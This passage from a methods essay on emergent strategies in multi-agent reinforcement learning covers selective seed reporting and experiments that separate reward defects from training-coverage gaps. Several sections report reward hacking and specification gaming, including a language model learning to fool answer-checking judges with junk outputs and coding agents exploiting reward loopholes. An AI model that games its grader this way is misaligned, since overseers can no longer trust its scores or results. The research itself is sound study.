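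Choosing seeds has a similar effect on frequencies. Suppose the four robots develop a relay in 4 of 20 runs, and relays move more boxes than turn-taking. A researcher who analyses only the five runs with the highest returns, perhaps just to study well-trained robots, will find a relay in four of them, which raises the frequency from 20% to 80%.

A study of simulated electric fish chose a single run in this way. Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*, trained groups of four agents that search for food, bite one another and emit electric pulses to sense their surroundings. Agents earned rewards for eating and lost some for being bitten, with larger losses for smaller agents. Nothing in the reward favoured chasing or communication. The researchers trained 20 seeds and tested each one. To compare them,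 they fitted a line to the food each agent ate:

$$\text{food}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{size}_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

To exclude groups in which some agents failed to forage, they removed seeds whose typical intercept $\beta_0$ was zero or negative. They then ranked the rest by total food eaten, the slope $\beta_1$, and how closely the agents followed the line. All detailed analyses of foraging, biting and signalling used the top-ranked seed. In that group, larger agents ate more and tended to bite smaller ones.

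The researchers reasonably chose a group that resembled real fish, so that they could switch off individual senses and see what changed. They fixed the ranking procedure in advance and describe the link between size and food as a confirmation, not an independent finding. Selection makes such a link likely. If slopes varied around zero purely by chance, the largest of 20 would on average be almost two standard deviations above zero.

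The same caution probably applies to the biting, because a group in which large agents get more food may well be one in which they drive others away. It applies less to findings with no obvious connection to the ranking, such as the irregular timing of the pulses. The many test episodes all come from one of the 20 training runs. They show that these behaviours can arise together and how they work in that group, but finding out how often they arise would require counting them in the other 19 runs too. The researchers call the chosen run representative, although a ranking of this kind picks an unusually good match rather than a typical run.

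Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, reported seeds 1, 2 and 4 and removed seed 3 from all conditions because one comparison condition collapsed with that seed. They trained pairs of agents to invent captions of five symbols for photographs. In the main method, the listener accepts a caption only if it fits what the listener sees. In the condition that collapsed, the listener accepts every caption, and with seed 3 the agents gave every image the same symbol repeated five times.

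The paper explains the exclusion and gives the main method's scores for the missing seed. With seed 3, the two agents found the right caption for an image in about 90% of tests on average, compared with about 88% for the included seeds. So the exclusion did not inflate the main method's average score. If anything, it weakened the paper's case, since one of the paper's conclusions is that selective listening prevents collapse.

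The exclusion matters a great deal for a count of collapses, though. Accepting everything led to complete collapse in at least one of four seeds, and the published averages leave that case out. The agents learned the collapsed code, so it belongs in the count, unlike a computer failure. A complete list of seeds would also clarify what happened to seed 0, which appears in a diagnostic test of the main method but not in the main results or the note on exclusions.

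### What a report on a strategy needs

Much of what Gorsane and colleagues ask for is useful for strategies too, especially the full settings, the code and the raw evaluation data. A report on the robots' relay would also need

- every run that was started, with its seed and how it ended;
- the number of runs with a relay and with each other strategy, out of all these runs;
- the rule for recognising a relay, fixed before the counted runs began, with any pilot runs used to develop it left out of the count;
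- saved policies from several points in training, not only the best or the last;
- the learning settings, reward, layouts and training length, including settings that the researchers tried and dropped.

Suppose the researchers start 12 runs. A disk failure ends one at episode 300, before any relay has appeared. In the 11 that finish, the robots form a relay in four, take turns in six, and never learn to move a box in one. The relay's frequency is 4 of 11 among finished runs and 4 of 10 among runs that learned the task. Both figures are reasonable, but a reader given only "4 of 10" would not know that one run failed to learn the task.

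The protocol's regular tests would be a convenient time to look for strategies. A run of 2 million steps includes 200 tests, so researchers could record when a relay first appears and whether it lasts. They would need to save the policies or recordings of the episodes, because returns alone don't show which agent carried which box.

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, propose a format for publishing such records from tests of agents built on language models. A rollout is the record of one episode. They examined 50 widely used code repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped episodes alongside the main score. Most dropped failures without showing a count, and some included them in the score without disclosing it.

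A rollout card contains the full record of the episodes, the rule used to score them, and a list of what that rule left out. Other researchers can apply a different rule to the same behaviour. When Masters and colleagues did this with saved outputs from existing benchmarks, some scores changed by up to 20.9 percentage points. They also reanalysed a published safety test and found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe came with forbidden actions.

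The proposal covers episodes rather than training seeds, so a complete card for one trained group would still describe only one run. But the idea extends easily to a set of runs. With recordings from all 12 groups of robots, another researcher could lower the threshold for a relay from 50% of boxes to 40% and recount without any new training. The list of omissions would include the disk failure and the robots that never moved a box.

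### Can researchers afford more runs?

The main objection to these requirements is the computing time they take. Each of Ochiai and colleagues' main runs took 29 to 71 GPU-hours, with a median of about 33. Running three seeds for each of their three pairings of agents took roughly 300 GPU-hours, and ten seeds would have taken about 1,000, not counting any comparison conditions. Gorsane and colleagues accept that such computing demands explain why many papers use few runs.

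One proposal is to pool results across tasks, which makes an average more precise without extra training. This does not help with a strategy that exists in only one task. For example, runs in other environments don't show how often robots form a relay at a particular doorway.

Faster simulators are more promising. Singh and colleagues note that the newer version of the StarCraft benchmark still runs a complete video game in the background, while environments written for GPUs can speed up the whole training loop. The gain is large when the simulator takes up most of the training time. Ochiai and colleagues would benefit little, because their agents learn from a fixed set of about 118,000 photographs.

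Researchers can also concentrate their runs on the claims that matter. Li and colleagues tested about 230 candidate algorithms per search, first in a short run with one seed. They trained the promising ones for longer with two seeds and fully trained only the last five, with three seeds each. This took 87 GPU-hours instead of an estimated 1,330. They warn that the short first stage can discard algorithms that start slowly. It would also miss strategies that emerge late in training. But some of the time saved could go to more seeds at the end. At their average of about two GPU-hours per full run, seven more seeds for the winning algorithm would take about 14 GPU-hours, or 16% of the search.

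A team that can do only three runs can still show that a strategy is possible, and if it publishes every run, a later count can include them. Four such teams would have 12 runs to combine, provided they used the same settings and the same rule for recognizing the strategy, and published every run.

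## Can frequency alone tell a reward defect from a coverage gap?

If the relay turns out to block the exit in an emergency, the designer needs to know whether to rewrite the reward or add training layouts. A count such as 4 of 10 runs seems to offer only a weak clue, because a faulty reward can produce a strategy in every run or in almost none, and so can training that covers too few situations.

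### Three kinds of fault

A reward defect exists when the reward as written scores a strategy higher than the reward's designer would on reflection. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. Practice with other starting positions would not have corrected this, because a flipped block earns the reward anywhere on the table.

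A coverage gap means that training or testing sampled too few of the situations that would have exposed a strategy's failure or led to a better one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end. The reward was correct, but in every training level, running right also led to the coin.

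A simulator flaw is an unintended property of the environment's rules or physics that a strategy exploits. Box surfing in hide-and-seek depends on a flaw that lets agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders flee the play area behind a shield of boxes.

Krakovna and colleagues would classify box surfing as a misspecified task because they count the training environment as part of the task's specification. But simulator flaws need a different fix, so it is useful to treat them separately here.

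One way to tell a reward defect from a coverage gap is to check how much reward the learned behavior would earn in the situation missing from training. In CoinRun, the reward drops once the coin moves, which indicates a coverage gap. With the Lego blocks, the reward stays high wherever they start, which indicates a reward defect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a task can have both faults. For example, the robots' reward might ignore blocked doors, and the layouts might also never require a quick exit.

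### Where the distinction comes from

Krakovna and colleagues drew on about 60 examples of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their examples include reward defects and simulator flaws.

Later the same year, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined a different problem, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers varied choices that don't affect ordinary test results, such as the random seed, then tested the models on harder or unusual inputs. Models for medical imaging, language processing and several other applications behaved differently from one another on these inputs.

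Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. In this failure, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and contrasted it with specification gaming, in which the training feedback is wrong. When a goal misgeneralizes, the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. Which one the system learns depends on its inductive biases (the built-in leanings of the network and the learning algorithm) and on chance, including the initial weights.

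D'Amour and colleagues also describe how to tell two causes of failure apart. Identically trained models should all show the same defect if the training data conflict with the intended use, but they should differ if training leaves the choice open. For emergent strategies, this suggests that the reward favours a strategy found in every run, while one found in a few runs is an accident.

That inference is safer in their setting than in multi-agent learning. They compared models with nearly equal test performance, so every model had solved the training problem about equally well. Groups of agents, however, often stop at equilibria with very different returns, and a run may lack a strategy only because learning never reached it.

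### Rare strategies that the reward favours

In the stag hunt, both hunters get the highest payoff by hunting the stag together, but when hunting it alone has a payoff of −5, only 4.1% of starting points lead to joint hunting. Suppose the designer wanted to protect stags and forgot to include this in the reward. The reward would be defective, but there would be a 43% chance that none of twenty seeds revealed the defect. A stronger learning algorithm might reveal it more often. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one misses.

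Experiments with known defects show how much the frequency can vary. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a second model, the judge, which compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers measured how often each judge did so, then counted the runs in which the model learned to exploit this defect.

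| Judge | Exploited on hard problems | Exploited on easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| xVerify, which is almost never fooled | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The first three judges were defective in every run, but the counts range from none to all. One reason is that training can reinforce a trick only if the model tries it. Lyu and colleagues calculate a trick's exposure as

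$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 here), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that use the trick, and FPR is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The original model used any of 14 known tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such answers per step, and in the main experiments no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

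The researchers added the tricks to a preliminary round of training to make exploitation likely enough to study. Without the added tricks, three runs on hard problems with the Qwen2.5-Math judge showed no exploitation. The amounts added also varied with the seed, so the 1 of 3 result in the table does not measure the effect of chance alone.

The difference between hard and easy problems comes from the learning algorithm, which scores each answer against seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers, the algorithm reinforces each accepted answer in proportion to $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. This is 2.47 when the judge accepts one answer and 0.54 when it accepts six. On a hard problem, a successful trick is often the only accepted answer, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. Someone who saw only that exploitation disappeared on easier problems might blame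 the choice of training problems, although the judge was wrong in both cases.

When a defect appears also varies. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs in which language models wrote code and could exploit known loopholes in the reward. They recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. This step varied even between runs with identical settings, and estimates of the median from five runs missed the median of five others by about 24% on average. Learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems also mattered. A better order for the same problems allowed training to continue 96.6% longer before exploitation became dominant. The frequency of a defect at a fixed step could therefore fall sharply even though the loophole was still there.

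### Regular strategies that the reward does not explain

A strategy that appears in every run probably depends on something the runs share. They share the reward, but also the physics and any situations missing from training. Changing the seed doesn't change any of these unless the program draws them at random.

Box surfing returned in several versions of hide-and-seek. Even if it appeared in 100 of 100 runs, that would not show that the reward was wrong. Seekers earn their reward for seeing a hider, as the designers intended. The flaw is in the physics, which every run shared, so changing the reward would not fix it.

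A coverage gap can also cause a consistent failure. Langosco and colleagues report that the agents' wrong goal in CoinRun was consistent across training seeds. A new seed could change an agent's initial weights, but the coin was at the right-hand end in every training run.

A partial gap can have the same effect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can accept a policy that follows a proxy, such as "run right", instead of the intended goal, such as "get the coin", even when some training levels separate the two. Let $\alpha$ be the share of levels that separate them, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy can be perfect in all other levels and loses at most 1 in each separating level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any policy within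 $\delta$ of the best possible return, it can therefore accept this one when $\alpha \le \delta$.

In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, they learned the right goal once 1% of levels had the cheese off the dish. A coverage gap shared across runs can therefore produce the same mistake regularly, even if every run includes a few situations that should expose it.

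If 1% of the robots' training episodes are emergencies, a relay that fails in all of them loses at most about 1% of the available return. If the relay also moves 5% more boxes in ordinary episodes, it may be the best strategy for that mix. The designer could then attribute the fault either to too few emergencies in training or to too small a penalty for failing in one.

Agents can also behave systematically where training leaves the choice open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. The reward had not determined which object they should prefer. Still, when the researchers used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about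 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Goals from an earlier stage of training also persisted after training on a different object.

Brown and Young trained one agent for each sequence of goals, so they did not measure agreement between seeds. But if the network and training history favour one choice, agents trained from many different seeds may well learn it, so a strategy could be common even if the reward does not favour it.

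### How much is a count worth?

To weigh a count, researchers can calculate how probable it is under each explanation and divide one probability by the other. The result is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reward defect predicts that the relay will appear in 40% of runs, and a coverage gap predicts 30%. For 4 of 10 runs, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.4^4 \times 0.6^6}{0.3^4 \times 0.7^6} \approx 1.25.$$

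The count favours the defect by only 1.25 to 1. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the count raises the probability of a defect from 50% to 56%. With one relay fewer, it would favour the gap by 1.24 to 1. A result of 40 in 100 would favour the defect by 9.6 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 at the same 40% share would take about 133 runs.

Counts are more useful when the predicted frequencies are far apart. If a defect would produce relays in 90% of runs and a gap in 50%, relays in all ten of ten runs would favour the defect by about 357 to 1. But such predictions are hard to justify. Suppose we can say only that a defect may produce any frequency from 0 to 100%, with all values equally likely. Each count from 0 to 10 then has a probability of 1/11. If the same is true of a coverage gap, the ratio is exactly 1 for every count, and more runs do not help.

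Better predictions require a model of how the strategy arises, and exposure is a starting point. In the 12 main runs where Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation, the first trick to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. For the relay, researchers could measure how often untrained robots happen to stand in the doorway during a delivery, and how much reward follows. They would still need to work out how these measurements translate into a frequency, and to make a separate prediction for the coverage gap.

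### What returns can add

Researchers can get more evidence from the same ten runs by comparing those with and without the strategy, first on return under the reward as written and then on whatever the designer cares about.

Suppose the relay groups shelve 60 boxes per episode and the turn-taking groups 50, but in a drill the relay groups take 40 seconds to leave the room and the turn-taking groups take 15. The relay earns more reward but does worse on the designer's measure, as one would expect from a reward defect. If the relay groups instead shelved only 40 boxes, they may have stopped learning before finding a better strategy, which would point towards a coverage gap. If they shelved more boxes and also left faster, the relay would need no repair, however rarely it appeared.

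These comparisons also need enough runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two rewards using three seeds for each. With one reward, a behavioural measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so its sign depended on the seed. With the other, it ranged from +0.063 to +0.110. Comparing one run per reward could therefore have suggested a large effect or none. Runs with the relay may also have higher returns because they learned faster, since strategies were not assigned to runs at random.

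Telling a reward defect from a coverage gap sometimes requires knowing how the reward scored the behaviour. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Training may have included too few harmful requests, which would be a coverage gap. However, the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred such advice, which would be a reward defect. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the cause open. Examining the original ratings might settle the question, but running more seeds could not.

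If the two strategies earn equal returns, the reward doesn't distinguish between them. The designer may still prefer one, since policies with equal returns can differ in robustness and in how they fail (*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

When the alternative strategies are mirror images, symmetry explains their frequency without a reward defect or a coverage gap. But this explanation is enough only if the strategies are also equivalent to the designer. If the emergency exit is on the left and the reward doesn't account for it, relays along the left and right walls earn the same return, even though the left one blocks the exit.

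### When several agents learn

When several agents learn together, an agent's return depends on its partners and opponents as well as its own strategy. A robot that stays in the doorway helps the group only if the others hand it boxes. If its teammates keep taking turns instead, the same behaviour may stop deliveries.

When one side's gain is the other's loss, averaging returns over all agents hides the effect of a strategy. In hide-and-seek, the two teams' visibility rewards cancel out when the teams are the same size, whether or not the seekers surf. Comparing only the seekers' returns doesn't fully solve the problem, because a run with both surfing and the hiders' defence against it could end with the same returns as a run with neither. Testing the seekers from every run against the same set of hiders would make their returns easier to compare.

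In games that mix cooperation and competition, a strategy can lower everyone's return while the reward favours it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns more by defecting, and an algorithm that learns from each agent's own reward may reinforce that choice. Comparing runs, however, would suggest that the reward favours cooperation. Besides comparing runs, it is therefore necessary to check whether one agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

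Other agents also determine which situations training covers. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained with a partner that knew the order, and learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative rewards. It had never trained with an unreliable partner. In self-play, partners differ from run to run, so each run may have its own coverage gap. A strategy that appears in 2 of 10 runs might come from a gap that only those two runs had.

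### Whose objective counts?

Pricing algorithms usually receive their own firm's profit as the reward. If two of them learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts, the firms' owners may see nothing wrong with the reward. Buyers and competition authorities would say that it leaves out the harm to customers. The owners might also consider it defective if they expected a fine larger than the extra profit. Whether the strategy reveals a reward defect therefore depends on who is judging it, even when its frequency is the same.

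High prices may also persist without punishment because the agents failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Chica and colleagues note that the pricing literature calls this spurious collusion, and calls collusion sustained by punishment genuine. Spurious collusion resembles a coverage gap, because training included too little experience of lower prices. The agents' owners miss a chance to earn more, but buyers pay high prices under either kind of collusion.

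Several findings suggest that some collusion is spurious. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes work in which Q-learning firms that explored enough did not collude. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites a study in which algorithms stopped colluding and priced competitively when they faced opponents they had not trained with. Too little exploration is one possible cause, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work that traces seemingly collusive prices to the structure of the learning rule.

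The cause may also differ between runs of one experiment. In Frick's study, punishment deterred price cuts in some tests, while in most of the others a firm would have gained almost nothing by cutting its price. A count of runs with high prices would therefore combine these two cases.

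## Which experiments separate the two explanations?

To find out why the four robots learn the relay, researchers have to change one training condition at a time and train again. Correcting the reward alone should make the relay rarer if the reward is at fault, while adding the missing situations alone should make it rarer if training covered too few.

### One change at a time

The basic experiment trains four groups of runs, called arms.

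| | Original situations | Missing situations added |
|---|---|---|
| **Original reward** | Unchanged arm | Coverage arm |
| **Corrected reward** | Reward arm | Combined arm |

Every arm uses the same learning algorithm, training length and rule for recognising the strategy. The outcome is the number of runs in each arm that produce the strategy. Ten or twenty seeds per arm are enough to detect that a common strategy has disappeared, but not that its frequency has changed slightly.

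The unchanged arm of the experiment needs new seeds, because the runs in which researchers first noticed a strategy probably overstate its frequency. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a similar control for agents built on language models, a "null intervention" that redraws one of an agent's decisions from the same policy and changes nothing else. The resulting spread of outcomes is a baseline for judging the effects of real changes.

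The combined arm matters because the two repairs may only work together. For example, if the corrected reward penalizes robots that leave too slowly in an emergency, but training contains no emergencies, the penalty never applies and the reward arm will look the same as the unchanged arm.

The correction should also target the outcome the designer cares about, not the strategy itself. A large enough penalty for standing in the doorway would remove the relay whether or not the original reward was faulty, so we could not use that result to identify the cause.

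### A toll on crowding

Zhang and Zhao tested a correction of this kind on agents on a ring of patches in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*. They measured welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs, which is about 2,199 when everyone moves at random. In the main conditions, every group whose cooperators learned had lower welfare than that. Across 4,080 runs at many learning rates, only one had higher welfare.

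The loss comes from crowding. Gathering in clusters raises the total crowding penalty from 352 under random movement to as much as 967. It hardly raises the total benefit, because cooperators produce the same amount of resource wherever they stand and the agents consume nearly all of it.

Each of the $n$ agents on a patch pays $n/20$, so together they pay $n^2/20$. The last agent to arrive raises that total by

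$$\frac{n^2 - (n-1)^2}{20} = \frac{n}{20} + \frac{n-1}{20}.$$

The agent bears the first part itself, but the second part falls on the other agents on the patch and is missing from its reward. If the designer wants the whole group to do well, this omission is a reward defect.

Zhang and Zhao subtracted the missing $(n-1)/20$ from each agent's reward during training, as a toll. They still measured welfare with the original payoffs, so the toll could not change the score directly. They paired each run that had the toll with a run that used the same seed but had no toll. The table shows averages over ten seeds, with the cooperators' learning rate first.

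| Learning rates | Welfare without toll | Welfare with toll | Clustering with toll | Bands without toll | Bands with toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05 | 1,977 | 2,203 | 1.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.05, 0.0125 | 1,599 | 2,193 | 1.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.1, 0.0125 | 1,463 | 2,182 | 1.9 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.2, 0.05 | 1,783 | 2,176 | 2.0 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.1, 0.00625 | 893 | 2,042 | 6.5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
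| 0.141, 0.0088 | 1,106 | 2,020 | 7.3 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.2, 0.00625 | 781 | 1,617 | 20.8 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Welfare rose in all 80 pairs of runs, 70 across the seven settings and ten in which only the cooperators learned. This is strong evidence that the reward caused much of the loss.

The counts of traveling bands are harder to interpret. At three settings the toll removed the bands from all ten runs, but at the setting in the last row they still traveled in eight of ten. A drop from ten to eight could easily be due to chance (Fisher's $p = 0.47$), although welfare at that setting more than doubled.

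The toll probably stopped most bands by breaking up the clusters they consist of, and the bands that remained seem to depend on how much clustering was left. The payoff is the same for moving left or right, but a researcher who counted only bands might have concluded that the reward made agents travel.

Removing the agents' left–right preference without retraining stopped nearly all the bands, but welfare stayed well below 2,199, at 1,973 with rates of 0.2 and 0.05 and at 1,471 with rates of 0.05 and 0.0125. The same system therefore had both a reward problem that appeared in almost every run and a convention that emerged only at some settings, in a direction determined by chance.

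### When a reward change misleads

Changing the reward can leave the cause of a strategy untouched. In the food-protection game that Baker and colleagues studied, the hiders learned to trap the seekers regardless of the penalty for going near the walls, which affected only how quickly they learned and the details of the trap. Without a penalty, one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the hiders kept to the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away.

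The trap was advantageous because trapped seekers collect no food, and the penalty did not change that. Whether the reward was defective depends on whether the researchers wanted safe food or the large fort they had expected.

A reward change can also remove a strategy without correcting the agents' incentives. In one variant of the ring, Zhang and Zhao raised the value of the resource to defectors from 6 to 6.5. At learning rates of 0.2 and 0.05, bands then traveled in none of three runs, compared with ten of ten before. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs ($p = 0.003$). But the new payoff did not penalize agents for crowding others. When only cooperators learned, they still formed strong clusters and lowered welfare to 1,800, compared with 2,264 for random movement.

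Some rewards mainly make a good strategy easier to find. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had a language model write new rewards for cooperative games. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents trained with the default reward left the second pot empty throughout eight recorded episodes. Agents trained with a new reward used both pots and delivered twelve dishes per episode instead of nine.

The default reward already gave 20 points for every dish, so using both pots would probably have scored higher under that reward too. If so, the default did not favour neglecting one pot, and training failed to find the better strategy. The comparison also used only one training seed. The new reward changed several things at once, and Urgun notes that the result does not show which mattered.

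For the final comparisons, Urgun trained ten matched seeds per reward in situations that the language model had not seen when it wrote the reward. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the average win rate rose from 27.3% to 96.1%. The learning algorithm and training budget were the same, so the increase came from the reward. Determining whether the reward also changed how often a particular tactic appeared would require classifying the runs.

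Scoring both strategies under both rewards helps separate the two explanations in such cases. If the old strategy scores higher under the old reward, that reward may be defective. If the new strategy already scores higher under the old reward, the new reward probably helped the agents learn.

### Changing what training covers

More varied training can remove an unwanted strategy or make one possible. Baker and colleagues reduced the variety of their hide-and-seek environment and recorded how many of the six stages emerged.

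| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2* |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2* |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

*Hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

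Box surfing, the fifth stage, emerged only in the more varied environments. Greater variety seems to have helped the agents progress far enough to exploit the flaw in the physics.

The table gives no seed counts, so each row may describe a single run. Even then, the results suggest that walls matter. Surfing emerged in all three rows with walls and in none of the four without. If walls made no difference, that split would occur by chance in 1 of 35 cases.

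But variety may not be the reason, because removing the walls also makes forts harder to build. A lone hider in an open room may never build one, and without forts the seekers have no reason to learn to use ramps. Keeping the walls in the same place in every episode would separate the two effects.

The ring variants are easier to interpret because each changes one property and has a reported count of runs in which bands traveled. At learning rates of 0.2 and 0.05, bands traveled in all three runs on a ring of 32 patches and in all three on a ring of 128. When the resource spread twice as fast between patches, bands traveled in two of three runs. That result is compatible with no effect ($p = 0.23$) or a large one.

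McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) offer a better model for the design in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained agents in four games on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 different levels, with ten runs for each number of levels (nine in Capture the Flag). Across runs with the same index, the larger sets of levels contained the smaller ones. They tested the agents on 100 new levels.

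Performance on the new levels generally improved as the number of training levels rose, and by about 1,000 levels the gap between training and new levels had almost disappeared. But performance on the training levels sometimes fell. In Capture the Flag, the agents' Elo rating, a measure of skill, peaked at 1,245 with 100 training levels on the level that all agents had trained on, then fell to 1,124 with 10,000. On new levels, the rating kept rising, from 258 with one training level to 1,369 with 10,000.

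Wider training can therefore make agents worse at the original task. If a strategy disappears from the coverage arm, the agents may have found a better one, or they may no longer be skilled enough to carry it out.

Training coverage also includes the partners an agent meets. McKee and colleagues trained populations of one to eight agents, and up to sixteen in Capture the Flag, all on a single level. Larger populations contained more varied behaviour and produced stronger agents in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. Population size had no detectable effect on rewards in a traffic game or an apple-harvesting game. These results are averages, so they do not show whether any strategy became more or less common.

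### Transplanting a strategy

Retraining from scratch tests whether agents find a strategy. To test whether they keep it, researchers can do a transplant, in which they start new runs from the saved weights of a group that uses the strategy, give each run a new seed, and let learning continue. They can also transplant one or more agents from that group into a group that uses a different strategy.

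In the stag hunt with $c = -5$, these two tests give opposite results. If a pair of stag hunters moves to a new run, each earns 4 and would earn only 3 by switching to hare, so the strategy survives small changes in behavior. If a single stag hunter joins a hare hunter, it earns −5 and could earn 1 by switching, so it soon stops hunting stag and the strategy cannot spread.

Tang and colleagues ran a form of the first test in their work on reward randomization. They trained agents under an altered reward, then continued training them under the original one. In Monster-Hunt, those agents ended with the best cooperative strategy, so agents in ordinary runs lacked it because they had failed to discover it.

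The second test resembles one from evolutionary game theory. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) measures the probability that one player with a given strategy takes over a population of $N-1$ others. If the strategies were equally successful, that probability would be $1/N$, or about 7% in a population of 14. The players in that model copy whole strategies instead of adjusting their own, so the numbers do not apply to learning agents, but $1/N$ is a useful example of a neutral baseline.

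Other published tests mix populations without further learning. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a territory game in which one aggressive outsider joins eight of the agents being tested. In another version, one tested agent joins eight aggressive ones. A group that has learned to share territory fairly but forgotten how to defend itself will do badly against the outsider, which would reveal a gap in the range of partners it trained with.

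Zhang and Zhao moved whole sets of trained defectors between groups. These defectors reduced clustering from 11.0 to 7.9 among the cooperators they had trained with, compared with defectors that moved at random. The same policies increased clustering from 24.7 to 45.6 and cut welfare from 1,759 to 883 among cooperators that had trained without learning defectors. Clustering fell in the first case and rose in the second in all ten runs. A strategy that looks harmless in its own group may therefore do damage in another, so a transplant experiment should include several host groups.

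Survival can also be misleading, because agents that explore very little in the new run may keep an inferior strategy without ever trying another, as the firms in the study by Chica and colleagues did. Researchers can restore the exploration of early training and run the same test on groups that start with the alternative strategy. If every group keeps the strategy it started with, the test provides little evidence about which one the reward favours.

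### Controls for side effects

Changing the reward may only slow learning down. Testing every arm at several training lengths and recording when the strategy emerges will often reveal this.

Starting values can also affect learning. On the ring, the agents' Q-tables start with values that suit the original payoffs. At ten agents per patch, the toll lowers each agent's payoff by 0.45 per unit of time, so the starting values are about 15% too high. This encourages agents to try new actions because they look better than familiar ones. Zhang and Zhao did not adjust the starting values. The mismatch probably has little effect on the overall gain in welfare, but it could matter more where defectors learn very slowly. Lowering the starting values in the tolled runs would remove it.

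The changed reward may also alter the basins of attraction, as the higher payoff for defectors may have done on the ring. A neutral arm can test for this by changing the reward by a similar amount without affecting the suspected fault, for example by penalizing the robots for standing in an irrelevant corner. If this penalty also removes the relay, the strategy is sensitive to reward changes in general.

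The matching control for the coverage arm adds variety unrelated to the suspected gap, such as new box colours. McKee and colleagues point out that levels can differ in ways that do not matter to the agents, so the number of levels is only a rough measure of coverage. Researchers should also check that agents in the coverage arm still perform well on the original layouts, and train them longer if they don't.

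The rule for recognising the strategy has to work in every arm of the experiment. A rule based on agents passing boxes in the doorway may miss a relay in a room with two doors, so someone should label a sample of runs by hand in the new environment too.

The two changed arms need a direct comparison, because a significant result for one repair and a non-significant result for the other do not show that only the first works.

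### Reading the results

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Correcting the reward removes the strategy, adding situations does not | A reward defect |
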